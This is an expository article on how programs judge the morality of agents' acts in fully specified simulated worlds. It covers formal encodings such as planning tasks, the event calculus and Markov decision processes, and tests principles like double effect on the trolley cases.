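# Automating moral judgement of agents in simulated environments

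## What an automated moral judgement is

Automated moral judgement is the use of a computer program to assess conduct. The program takes a description of what someone did and returns a verdict, such as that the act was permissible, the result was harmful or the person is to blame. It is part of machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy whose researchers try to give machines some capacity for moral reasoning. Simulated worlds suit this work because their designers can specify everything that exists in them, everything anyone in them can do, and what follows from each action.

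*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) has a small example with characters from the Robin Hood legend. Each character can give, steal, tax, court or wait. The condition for giving is that the giver is not poor, and the consequences are that the receiver becomes rich and the giver becomes poor. Little John gives to Peter, and the program computes how Robin Hood should judge Little John.

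Robin believes that Paul is the only poor person around. He has a moral rule in favour of generosity to the poor, and he ranks six ethical principles that differ in the priority they give to duty and desire. No available act satisfies his top principle, which requires an act to be moral, desirable and possible. Only giving to Paul satisfies the second, so Robin counts that as the rightful act. Little John gave to Peter instead, so the verdict on him is "unethical". When Cointe and colleagues replaced Robin's beliefs with Little John's, according to which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and ran the test again, the verdict was "ethical".

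To reach either verdict, the program needed a list of the characters and their circumstances, the conditions and effects of each action, a record of what Little John did, and a set of beliefs to reason from. It also needed Robin's moral rules and his ranking of principles, which can't be derived from facts such as who is rich. Under the program's rules, "unethical" means any act other than the one Robin ranks best, so Little John would have received the same verdict if he had stood still.

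### The act, the outcome and the agent

Whether Little John acted permissibly, whether he did harm and whether he deserves blame are separate questions, and the example as it stands cannot settle all of them. Cointe and colleagues wrote the characters' beliefs directly into the program instead of deriving them from the state of the world, so the program doesn't specify whether Peter is actually rich. Suppose a designer adds that fact, and Robin turns out to be right. Peter was already rich, Little John is now poor, and Paul is no better off. Two men are now poor instead of one, which is worse on any view that counts poverty as bad. The act also falls outside Robin's rule, since the receiver was not poor. But Little John thought he was helping a poor man, and unless he was careless in forming that belief, it is hard to see what to blame him for.

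The mismatch can run the other way. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) describes a case in which John wants to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work, but is misinformed and accidentally tells her the truth. Sally loses nothing, yet a Kantian would call the action wrong because John intended to deceive her. On that view, judging the act already requires considering the agent's state of mind, so moral theories draw the line between judging acts and judging agents in different places.

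Philosophers have names for parts of this division. Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, distinguishes theories of value, which sort good things from bad ones, from theories of obligation, which sort right choices from wrong ones. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that Floridi and Sanders distinguish an agent's accountability from its responsibility. An agent is accountable for something if the agent is its source and the thing is open to moral assessment. To be responsible, the agent must also have had the relevant intentional states. A simulated thief with no representation of ownership could be accountable for a theft without being responsible for it.

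A bad state of affairs at the end of a story is not always harm that the agent caused. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) uses a counterfactual test, under which an action causes harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. By this test, Little John caused his own poverty but not Paul's, since Paul would have been poor whatever Little John did.

### Complete facts and an agreed standard

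A fully specified environment is a simulated world whose designer has defined every state, every available action and the effects of each action in advance. Chess is a familiar example. Slavkovik points out that a chess program works on a digital representation of the position rather than a physical board. Lindner and colleagues describe their simulated worlds as planning tasks, which consist of a set of variables, actions with preconditions and effects, a starting state and a goal. These four parts are enough to compute everything that can happen.

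They are not enough to compute whether any of it is wrong. Lindner and colleagues therefore add a function *u* that assigns a number to each fact and to each action open to the agent. Negative numbers mean morally bad, zero means indifferent and positive numbers mean good. The planning task does not determine these numbers. The modeller can even give an action a neutral value when all its effects have negative values. Lindner and colleagues deliberately allow this because some moral theories treat actions as good or bad in themselves.

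The separation follows an argument by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)*, he is famous for the view that one cannot simply deduce statements of obligation from statements of fact. Robin Hood's simulated world contains facts about who is rich and who gave what to whom. None of these facts includes the word "wrong", so no one can deduce a verdict of "wrong" from them without adding a rule that connects the word to the facts. A designer could add a variable named "wrong" and set it to true after every theft, but the designer would then have made the moral decision while writing the description.

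Hume's own meaning is less certain. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, notes that philosophers call the claim "Hume's Law" and that the interpretation of the passage behind it is controversial. According to *Ought and Is* in First Things, Hume was finishing an attack on moral rationalism, roughly the view that reason alone reveals moral distinctions, and he went on to ground obligation in moral sentiment. On this narrower reading, the builder of an automated judge still has to supply something beyond the facts, namely somebody's sentiments of approval and disapproval.

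The verdict therefore has four inputs, which one can write as

verdict = *J*(Π, π, *u*, *p*)

where Π is the description of the environment, π is the act or plan under assessment, *u* is the moral valuation and *p* is the ethical principle, the rule that turns the other inputs into a verdict. Complete knowledge of the facts settles Π and π. People have to choose *u* and *p*, and the choice of *p* matters even after they have agreed on every number in *u*: in the trolley problem, where pulling a lever kills one person and saves five, Lindner and colleagues find the same plan permissible under a utilitarian principle and impermissible under a principle of doing no harm.

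This account is compatible with objective moral truth. If one moral standard is correct, only a judge that applies it returns correct verdicts. Someone still has to choose the standard, however. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that the existence of objective moral values is controversial, and that even those who accept them admit that finding out what is permissible is a harder kind of task than recognising a giraffe in a picture.

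People still make this decision when a program uses machine learning, but they make it at a different stage. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources that researchers draw on for moral guidance, including written rules, estimates of consequences, and sets of examples from experts, the general public and social media. A program that learns from such examples has no written principle, and its standard comes from the people who labelled them and the researcher who picked those people. The choice is easier to see in *Principles2Plan* (2025), a system for producing plans that respect ethical principles. The user supplies the principles, a language model turns them into detailed rules, and the user then reviews and ranks the rules before the planning software runs.

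### Three families of moral theory

Most of the principles people have tried to program come from three traditions, which *Consequentialism* (Vallentyne, 2006) calls the main general approaches to moral theory.

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Classic utilitarians, for example, think that breaking a promise is wrong only because of the unhappiness it causes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

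Deontologists hold that an act is right if it complies with the moral rules or duties that apply to it. On this view, good results do not excuse a breach of duty, and in many versions the agent's intentions also matter.

Virtue ethicists define a good act as one that shows the dispositions of a good person, such as courage or benevolence.

Tolmeijer and colleagues apply all three theories to a woman on the subway who steps in when teenagers harass an elderly man. A consequentialist approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, a deontologist because there is a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist because she was brave and kind. They would each need different data to reach that judgement. The consequentialist needs to know how everyone fared and how they would have fared otherwise. The deontologist needs a list of duties and a description of the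 act precise enough to match against it. Virtue is the hardest to judge from a record of behaviour, because an act that looks brave can be done for a bad reason. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that machine ethics researchers have seldom used virtue ethics.

Moral particularism casts doubt on the whole project. Particularists deny that any general principle applies to all situations, and they treat moral rules as rough guides that can always fail in a new case. If they are right, a judge with a fixed principle will sometimes be wrong, however good its data are. A closed simulation reduces this problem because the designer can list every possible situation and look for those where the principle gives an unacceptable answer, though this is practical only when the list is short.

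### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009), by the philosopher James Moor, gives the usual classification of machines by the role ethics plays in how they work. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as camel riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, as when a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what should be done. Full ethical agents can do this too, and they also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's model is a normal adult human.

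Slavkovik warns that these definitions do not give a working test. A machine's impact is hard to measure (a mobile phone helps to solve crimes but also makes surveillance easier), and telling an implicit agent from an explicit one requires inspecting its programming. The second difficulty is smaller in a simulation, where the researcher usually has the code.

A judge with a stated principle comes closest to Moor's explicit agents, and he allowed for a computer that only gives ethical advice. The judge can assess any kind of agent. If a simulated cash machine pays out the wrong sum, for example, the judge can record the bad outcome without assuming that the machine understands money. Many people would reserve blame for full ethical agents, however, and Moor suggests holding lesser machines causally responsible and repairing them. He also recommends describing complex programs as if they had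 beliefs and goals, to predict and explain what they do. A judge can likewise assess a simulated agent from the beliefs and goals in its code, and leave open whether the agent can be blamed.

In 2009, Moor thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lacked common-sense knowledge, and remarked that they worked best in well-defined domains. A fully specified environment is such a domain. Its designer has already written in that a gift leaves the giver with less, so the judge doesn't need common sense to work that out.

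### Judging and choosing

Research in machine ethics covers programs that assess an act, which Tolmeijer and colleagues call "judgment provision", and programs that decide what to do, which they call "action selection/execution". The same formal test can serve both. A judge applies *J* once, to the plan the agent carried out. A program that chooses its own acts can apply *J* to every plan it might carry out, discard the ones that fail, and pick among the rest by its ordinary goals, such as speed or cost. Cointe and colleagues designed their model for both uses, and the Robin Hood program combines them. It first computes what Robin himself should do and then compares Little John's act with the answer.

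Choosing actions differs from judging them in at least two ways. The first is that a program that chooses must settle on some plan, even if that plan is to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues take from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics a principle that forbids both causing harm and failing to prevent it. Under this principle, every plan in their trolley cases is impermissible, including doing nothing. A program that judges can report that result, but the result doesn't help a program that has to decide whether to pull the lever.

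The other difference is that a program choosing its own actions can use only its own beliefs, while a judge has to decide whose beliefs to use. Cointe and colleagues call a judgement blind when the judge uses only its own beliefs and standards, partially informed when it uses some of the agent's, and fully informed when it uses all of them. More information about the agent does not always lead to a better verdict. A fully informed judge checks whether agents followed their own code, so an agent that follows a cruel code will pass.

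A program can compute a verdict from any finite description and explicit principle. A planning task like those Lindner and colleagues use has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, so it has finitely many states. Ten yes-or-no variables, for example, give 1,024. If the principle is a precise condition on those states and the actions that connect them, a program can check whether the condition holds. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) treats this as a form of model checking, the mechanical testing of a logical formula against a given structure. The same method also gives a reason for the verdict, such as that a plan is impermissible because lying is bad. People can accept that a program can do this and still disagree about whether the description leaves out something that matters, which principle to use, whether the computation will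 finish in a reasonable time, and whether a verdict on a simulated act also applies to the real act it resembles.

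## Describing the situation to a program

Before a judge can apply a principle, someone must write Π, the description of the environment, in a notation that a program can process. Four notations recur in machine ethics: structural causal models, planning tasks, the event calculus and Markov decision processes. They differ mainly in how they handle time, chance and events that the agent did not choose.

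Two versions of the trolley problem show the differences. In the switch case, a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people onto a side track with one person on it. In the footbridge case, there is no side track, and the bystander can save the five only by pushing a big man off a bridge into the tram's path, which kills him.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper he wrote with Max Kleiman-Weiner, divides the variables into two sets. Factors outside the model fix the values of the exogenous variables, and the equations then fix the values of the endogenous ones. For the switch case he uses three endogenous variables. *A* is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not, *O*₁ is 1 if the five people die,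 and *O*₂ is 1 if the person on the side track dies. The equations for the two outcomes are

*O*₁ = 1 − *A*

*O*₂ = *A*

An exogenous variable determines which action the agent takes. Halpern considers only acyclic models, in which no variable can affect itself. Once the exogenous variables have values, such a model has exactly one solution, which a program finds by working through the equations in order.

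These models are well suited to counterfactual questions. Suppose the agent pulled the lever, and the judge needs to know what would have happened if he had not. The program replaces the equation for *A* with *A* = 0 and solves again, which gives *O*₁ = 1 and *O*₂ = 0. This operation, called an intervention, changes only the act and whatever depends on it.

Halpern handles chance by assigning probabilities to whole causal settings, each consisting of a model and values for its exogenous variables. In one of his variants, five people die whatever the agent does, and pulling the lever cuts a sixth person's chance of death from 1 to 0.2. A modeller can write this as two settings, one with probability 0.8 in which pulling the lever saves the sixth person, and one with probability 0.2 in which it doesn't.

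The switch equations do not represent the tram, the track or the passage of time. A modeller can add variables for each stage of the tram's journey, and Halpern notes that the framework could cover sequences of actions that follow a strategy. But the equations for a long sequence soon become awkward to write by hand.

### Planning tasks with outside events

Planning tasks represent change over time. A fact gives a value to one variable, such as *lever = right*, and a state gives a value to every variable. Actions move the world from one state to the next. Lindner and colleagues extend the basic planning task described earlier with two features that the trolley cases need.

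An exogenous action is an event that happens at fixed times without the agent, provided its preconditions hold. At each step, the program applies the agent's action and then any exogenous action that is due. The empty action has no preconditions and no effects. If a plan ends before the last exogenous action, the program adds empty actions until that event has happened, so it can trace "do nothing" like any other plan.

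Effects can also be conditional. Pulling the lever moves it left if it is on the right, and right if it is on the left. The tram's movement, an outside event that Lindner and colleagues call *advance*, also depends on the lever's position. Their full encodings of the two cases follow, with *man* for the one person and *men* for the five.

| | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | *man*: alive or dead; *men*: alive or dead; *tram*: start, left or right; *lever*: left or right | *man*: on bridge or dead on track; *men*: alive or dead |
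| Starting state | man alive, men alive, tram at start, lever right | man on bridge, men alive |
| Agent's actions | *pull* (no precondition): moves the lever to the other side; or the empty action | *push* (the man must be on the bridge): makes him dead on track; or the empty action |
| *Advance* | at times 1 and 2: a tram at the start moves to the side the lever points to; a tram on the right kills the men; a tram on the left kills the man | at time 1: if the man is still on the bridge, the men die |
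| Goal | men alive | men alive |
| Value of facts | men alive 5, men dead −5, man alive 1, man dead −1, all tram and lever positions 0 | men alive 5, men dead −5, man on bridge 1, man dead on track −1 |
| Value of the act | *pull* 0 | *push* −1 |

If the bystander pulls the lever at time 0, the tram moves to the left track at time 1 and kills the man at time 2. If she does nothing, it moves to the right track and kills the five. She has to act at time 0, because the tram will have left its starting position by her next chance to pull the lever. The footbridge case ends sooner. A push at time 0 puts the man on the track, and *advance* has no effect at time 1 because it requires a man on the bridge, and he is no longer there.

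Lindner and colleagues define the value of a state as the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it, and they judge consequences by the value of the final state:

*u*(*s*) = Σ *u*(*v* = *d*), summed over every fact *v* = *d* that is true in *s*

In the switch case, pulling the lever leaves the five men alive and the one man dead, so the total is 5 − 1 = 4. Doing nothing leaves the five men dead and the one man alive, so the total is −5 + 1 = −4. The footbridge totals are the same, 4 for pushing and −4 for doing nothing.

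Neither total includes the −1 for the act of pushing, because the sum covers only facts in the final state. Including it would lower the score for pushing to 3, still far above −4. The −1 is meant for principles that assess acts directly. Those principles, and ones that consider the means by which the five survive, can distinguish the two cases, which a principle based only on final totals must treat alike.

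### The event calculus

Lindner and colleagues attach outside events to clock times. In the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, a modeller can describe events by their effects on fluents. Fluents are properties that can change over time, such as "group 1 is alive". An inertial fluent stays true until some event ends it, so the modeller doesn't have to restate at every step that the people on the track are still alive.

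In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) wrote the trolley problem in this form, as a list of logical rules from which a solver computes the possible courses of events. They added automatic events, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, five people are on section 4, one is on section 3 of the side track, and one is on the bridge. The automatic event *run* moves the train forward one section. Another, *crash*, happens whenever the train and a group of people are on the same section. It kills the group, stops the train, and takes priority over *run*.

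In the same world, the agent can either switch the train to the side track or push the person off the bridge. There is no rule that pushing saves five people. In the solver output printed by Berreby and colleagues, the push happens at time 0 and the train hits the fallen person on section 2 at time 2. The program derives from this that the crash on section 4 never happens.

Berreby and colleagues built their model this way in response to earlier work by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, whose program had a separate set of rules for each trolley case. The rules for the switch case labelled the death as an unintentional killing, and those for the push case labelled it as intentional. A principle against intentional killing could separate the cases only because of those labels. Berreby and colleagues wanted to describe the situation without ethical terms and put the ethical rules in a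 layer on top.

They also give a reason for preferring the event calculus to structural causal models. In the equation *O*₁ = 1 − *A*, pulling the lever and leaving it alone are two values of one variable, and nothing in the notation marks one as an act and the other as an omission, a distinction that matters to anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die. The notation also doesn't distinguish a standing condition, such as a train being on a track, from a change, such as its arrival. The event calculus does, by representing conditions as fluents and changes as events.

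Fluents can put the train in two places at once, as happens in the printed output for the switch case. At time 0 the switch puts the train on the side track, while *run* moves it to section 1 of the main track, and the program's rules make both positions true at time 1. The false position lapses a step later and doesn't affect who dies. This conflict could not arise in the encoding by Lindner and colleagues, where *tram* is a single variable with one value at a time.

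Berreby and colleagues allow at most one automatic event at each time point. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) uses a related language in which several events can happen at once. Its example is a village that takes its drinking water from a river downstream of two factories, one making connected speakers and the other life-saving medicines. While the medicine factory's treatment plant is out of order, wastewater from either factory is enough to overwhelm the village's water plant. Starting production is an action, while discharging wastewater and the water plant failing are outside events that happen when their conditions hold. If both factories start production at the same moment, the description records the two starts as simultaneous, so the modeller does not have to invent an order for them.

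### Markov decision processes

In the planning and event-calculus encodings above, the same actions from the same starting state always have the same result. In a Markov decision process, an action can have several possible results, each with its own probability. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) defines the process as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that gives the probability of reaching state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function that gives the immediate value of an action in a state. A deterministic planning task corresponds to the special case where every transition probability is 0 or 1.

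Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, apply the method to an older dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it. His regular delivery arrives in two hours. In each hour he waits, he dies with probability 0.6. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

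Suppose each death counts as −10 and nothing else counts. Taking the insulin at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

To evaluate waiting, the program works backwards from the deadline. The last hour is worth 0.6 × (−10) = −6. The first hour is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4, because with probability 0.4 Hal survives it and faces the last hour. The general formula for a policy π, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state and time, is

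*V*(*s*, *t*) = Σ *P*(*s*, π(*s*, *t*), *s*′) [*R*(*s*, π(*s*, *t*), *s*′) + *V*(*s*′, *t* + 1)], summed over every next state *s*′

where *P* is the transition probability and *R* the reward.

The calculation favours theft but gives the theft itself no weight. A modeller could add a penalty for stealing, but would then have to decide how many thefts are as bad as a death. Kolker and colleagues similarly object that if an injury is −10 and a death is −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people believe. Their version lets each moral theory replace the number with its own kind of information, such as a list of duties for a deontologist.

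Rewards raise another problem for a judge because engineers normally use them to represent the agent's task. If one number covers both delivering a parcel and injuring a pedestrian, a good score may reflect only fast delivery. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), an ordinary Markov decision process cannot separate the moral dimension from the instrumental one, but a multi-objective process can, because its reward is a list of numbers with an entry for each. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein separate the two differently, by having an agent optimise its task while following an ethical framework.

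The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Moral judgement, however, often depends on the agent's past. A promise by Hal never to enter Carla's house would not affect how the insulin works, but it might affect the verdict. The modeller therefore has to store any such promise in the state, which makes the model larger.

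### Hidden information

Chance is different from ignorance, as a change to the insulin example shows. In the version above, the probability that Carla dies after the theft is 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, which represents chance events that are still unsettled when Hal acts. Suppose instead that Hal doesn't know whether Carla has a spare supply. That fact is settled before he acts, and he could find it out by phoning her. If he doesn't bother to, the judge may hold that against him.

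A partially observable Markov decision process can represent this. The agent does not see the state. It receives observations, such as Carla's answer, and maintains a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the states it might be in. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* defines the process without a reward function, which keeps questions of value out of the description. The definition consists of states, actions, observations, and the probabilities of transitions, initial states and observations.

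*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016) treats ethical learning and decision-making in general as solving such a process, and tests the idea on two toy dilemmas, Cake or Death and Burning Room. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, points out that because the agent learns from what it can observe, the designer has to ensure that the right behaviour can, at least in principle, be worked out from those observations. A judge in a simulation has an easier task, because it can read the true state from the program and needs the agent's observations only to work out what the agent could have known.

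### What the modeller has already decided

Whoever wrote each of these descriptions made choices that the notation did not require, starting with which facts to include. The trolley encodings by Lindner and colleagues leave out people's ages, their families and whether their jobs require them to be on the track. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of compulsory vaccination, where the judgement changes if a significant part of the population is allergic to the vaccine, and changes radically if the allergic people mostly belong to one ethnic group. A program whose description lacks a variable for allergies will return the same verdict in all these situations.

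How the modeller connects actions to outcomes also matters. Sarmiento and colleagues criticise encodings in which pulling the lever directly causes a death, because they make the act resemble a shooting. They also criticise comparing the start with the end and attributing every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the tram arrives, that method attributes the murder to the bystander. They recommend that the action affect only the tram's movement and that the death follow from that movement. Lindner and colleagues encode the switch case this way, but in their footbridge encoding, *push* changes the man from "on bridge" to "dead on track" in one step, before the tram has moved.

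The list of available actions determines what the agent could have done instead. The footbridge bystander can push or do nothing, but cannot shout a warning. Nashed and colleagues describe a power company that can set its price to low, normal or high. If a modeller leaves out "normal", the system will sometimes overcharge customers because the right option isn't on its list. The same omission could make an agent's conduct look unavoidable to a program judging it.

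Lindner and colleagues score the five people at 5 and the one person at 1, which assumes that lives count equally and that their value adds up. They score survival as well as death, so each death lowers the total by two points, one for the value lost and one for the penalty. If only deaths had a score, the totals would be −1 for acting and −5 for not acting. The order would be the same, but acting would no longer have the positive total that some principles require. Berreby and colleagues start from rights instead of numbers, and treat an event as undesirable if it violates a right.

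Lindner and colleagues score only the final state, so an injury that heals before the end does not affect the score. They leave it to the modeller to record temporary harms, for example with a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true. A Markov decision process gives a reward at every step, so a temporary harm can count without an extra fact.

The modeller also has to decide how to represent inaction. Halpern represents it as *A* = 0. Lindner and colleagues use an empty action, and neither trolley encoding gives it a moral value of its own. Kolker and colleagues treat waiting as an ordinary action with a 0.6 chance of death. In the program by Berreby and colleagues, the agent must choose either the switch or the push and cannot do nothing. These choices are hard to defend as morally neutral because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues observe, a decision not to act has a moral dimension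 of its own. They cite the debate over active and passive euthanasia.

### Which notation to use

A structural causal model is usually enough to describe a single choice with a handful of outcomes. It is short, and a program can use it directly to work out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

A long plan calls for a planning task or the event calculus. Planning tasks suit worlds where outside events follow a timetable and the judge needs to search for alternative plans. The event calculus is better when events trigger other events, because the modeller writes each rule once and the solver works out the chain. If several agents act at the same time, the language has to allow simultaneous events, as Sarmiento and colleagues' language does.

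When actions have uncertain results, a Markov decision process is the natural choice, preferably with moral value kept separate from the task reward. A partially observable Markov decision process is worth the extra complexity only if the agent lacked information that affects the verdict, as Hal lacked information about Carla's supply.

A judge often needs less information than the agent did, because the outcomes of chance events are known once a simulated run is over. The judge can replay the recorded actions and events as a deterministic plan to find out who was harmed and by what. To decide whether the agent took an unreasonable risk, the judge also needs the original probabilities, including those of outcomes that never occurred.

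## Testing whether an act or plan was permissible

Lindner and colleagues wrote six ethical principles as exact conditions on plans. A program can check some of them by comparing values, and others by running altered copies of the plan and checking how they end. Each test returns "permissible" or "impermissible".

The tests apply to whole plans because judging one action at a time can give absurd results. A utilitarian program that judged each step separately would forbid a surgeon's first cut because the cut by itself leaves the patient worse off, even when the operation saves his life.

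### Tests on values and alternatives

Under the deontological test, a plan ⟨*a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁⟩ is permissible if and only if

*u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action *a*ᵢ in the plan

The program looks up the value of each action and ignores the action's consequences. This is a simplified version of deontology, because the modeller has to express every duty as a number beforehand.

Under the utilitarian test, a plan that ends in state *s*ₙ is permissible if and only if

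*u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s*′) for every reachable state *s*′

Read literally, this would rule out every plan in the trolley cases. Everyone is alive at the start, which gives a total of 6, and no plan can keep the total that high. Lindner and colleagues treat the tram's movement as unavoidable, so the program compares only the outcomes after the tram has finished moving.

The rule drawn from Asimov's first law also depends on the agent's alternatives. A plan passes if no alternative would have prevented any of the morally bad facts that are true at the end. The alternatives must include every sequence of actions open to the agent, even those that fail to achieve the goal. Otherwise pulling the lever would pass, since no plan that saves the five also spares the one. The program checks each harm separately, so a plan can fail because an alternative avoids one death, even if that alternative causes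 five others.

### Causing harm

The do-no-harm test requires the program to work out which harms the plan caused. To do this, it replaces an action with the empty action and reruns the plan, with outside events still happening at their usual times. If the harm disappears, the action caused it.

Removing one action from a plan can make a later one impossible. If a robot plans to unlock a door and then open it, removing the first step leaves the second without its precondition. Normally the whole plan would then be inapplicable. For counterfactual runs, Lindner and colleagues change this rule so that the program skips any action whose precondition fails and continues with the next.

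A plan passes the do-no-harm test if every bad fact in its final state would still be true no matter which subset of its actions the program removed. A plan in which a robot treats a patient's wound and then reopens it fails, because removing only the second action would leave the patient healed. Removing both actions would not reveal this harm, because the patient would still have the original wound. Lindner and colleagues contrast this test with a rule that Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed in 1994, which accepts harm at the end of a plan if the same harm existed at the beginning.

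Subsets also matter when two of an agent's acts would each cause the same harm. If the agent poisons a man and then shoots him, removing either act alone leaves the man dead, but removing both saves him. The plan therefore fails the test.

The test works less well when the other cause lies outside the plan. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) describes an agent who shoots someone already about to die of poison. The shot is not a "but-for" cause of the death, because the victim would have died without it. If a planning task treats the poison as an outside event and records only that the victim is dead at the end, the shooting passes the do-no-harm test. A modeller can prevent this by adding another bad fact, such as "the victim was shot", but has to foresee the need.

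Any plan that passes the Asimov test also passes the do-no-harm test. If no alternative would have avoided a harm, leaving out parts of the plan would not have avoided it either.

### Using harm as a means

Many people think that harming someone as a side effect is less serious than using the harm to get what one wants. To tell the two apart, the program deletes an action's effect but keeps the action. According to Lindner and colleagues, a fact is a means to a goal if the plan achieves the goal but would fail if some of its actions no longer had that fact as an effect. A plan passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test if no bad fact in its final state is a means to any part of the goal.

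The words "some of" are needed because an effect can occur more than once, so the program has to try deleting every combination of its occurrences. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object in the room becomes visible. The program has to delete the illumination from both actions, because either one alone lights the room. But if a plan presses a toggle switch twice, the program has to delete only one press, because deleting both leaves the light in the same final state.

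This test is not always more lenient than do-no-harm. Lindner and colleagues construct a case in which an outside event will cause a harm whatever the agent does, so the plan passes do-no-harm. The agent's action also causes the harm, slightly earlier. If the action had all its other effects but did not cause the harm, the plan would miss its goal, so the harm is a means to that goal and the plan fails this test.

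The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, combines several of these ideas. In the version by Lindner and colleagues, a plan is permissible if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. It passes the deontological test.
2. At least one fact in the agent's goal is morally good.
3. No fact in the goal is morally bad.
4. It passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test.
5. The total value of the final state is greater than 0.

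Conditions 2 and 3 use the agent's stated goal to represent its intentions. Condition 5 is weaker than utilitarianism because the outcome has to be good on balance but need not be the best available.

### Verdicts on the two trolley cases

The table below gives the result of each test and the step that decides it. The plans are pulling the lever in the switch case, pushing the man in the footbridge case, and doing nothing in either case.

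| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible: *pull* has value 0 | Impermissible: *push* has value −1 | Permissible: the empty action is neutral |
| Utilitarian | Permissible: 4 is more than −4 | Permissible: 4 is more than −4 | Impermissible: −4 is less than 4 |
| Do no harm | Impermissible: without *pull*, the man lives | Impermissible: without *push*, the man stays on the bridge | Permissible: there is no action to remove |
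| Asimov | Impermissible: doing nothing would have spared the man | Impermissible: doing nothing would have spared the man | Impermissible: acting would have spared the five |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible: delete the man's death and the five still live | Impermissible: delete "dead on track" and the five die | Permissible: the plan misses its goal, so nothing is a means to it |
| Double effect | Permissible: all five conditions hold | Impermissible: conditions 1 and 4 fail | Impermissible: the total is −4, so condition 5 fails |

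Lindner and colleagues apply double effect only to pulling and pushing, but their definition implies that doing nothing also fails, so neither option in the footbridge case passes. They may not have intended this, since condition 5 refers to the goal state that the plan reaches, and doing nothing doesn't reach the goal. Traditional defenders of double effect use it to decide when someone may cause harm, and would normally allow the bystander to leave the man alone.

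Three of the tests (deontological, instrumental-harm and double-effect) permit pulling and forbid pushing, which matches many people's intuitions. The deontological test distinguishes the two cases only because the modeller gave pushing a value of −1, whereas the instrumental-harm test uses the causal structure and not that value.

### How the encoding changes the verdict

Suppose the modeller sets the value of pushing to 0, reasoning that a push is just a bodily movement and any wrong lies in its results. The deontological test then permits pushing. The other single-principle tests don't use the values of actions, so their verdicts stay the same. Double effect still forbids pushing, but now only because condition 4 fails.

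The instrumental-harm verdict depends instead on how the man's state is encoded. In the original encoding, one variable records both where he is and whether he is alive, and *push* changes it from "on bridge" to "dead on track". Deleting this effect therefore leaves him alive on the bridge, and the tram kills the five.

A modeller could use two variables instead. One, *position*, is "bridge" or "track" and has no moral value. The other, *life*, is worth 1 if the man is alive and −1 if he is dead. The push changes his position. When the tram advances, it kills him if he is on the track and kills the five if he is on the bridge. The totals are still 4 for pushing and −4 for doing nothing.

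Now the only bad fact after a push is that the man is dead. When the program deletes this effect and reruns the plan, he is alive on the track and his body still stops the tram. The five survive, so by the definition his death is not a means to saving them. His position is a means, but it has a value of 0 and the test covers only bad facts. Pushing therefore passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test, whether the modeller attaches the death to the push or to the tram.

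| Encoding of the footbridge case | Deontological | Do no instrumental harm | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible (conditions 1 and 4) |
| *Push* has value 0 | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible (condition 4) |
| Position and death separate | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible (condition 1) |
| Both changes | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

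With both changes, the principle of double effect allows the bystander to push the man off the bridge, although the story is unchanged. The new encoding is arguably more accurate, because in the original the man dies before the tram moves. A careful modeller who took Sarmiento and colleagues' advice to let a death follow from the tram's movement would arrive at the version that permits the push.

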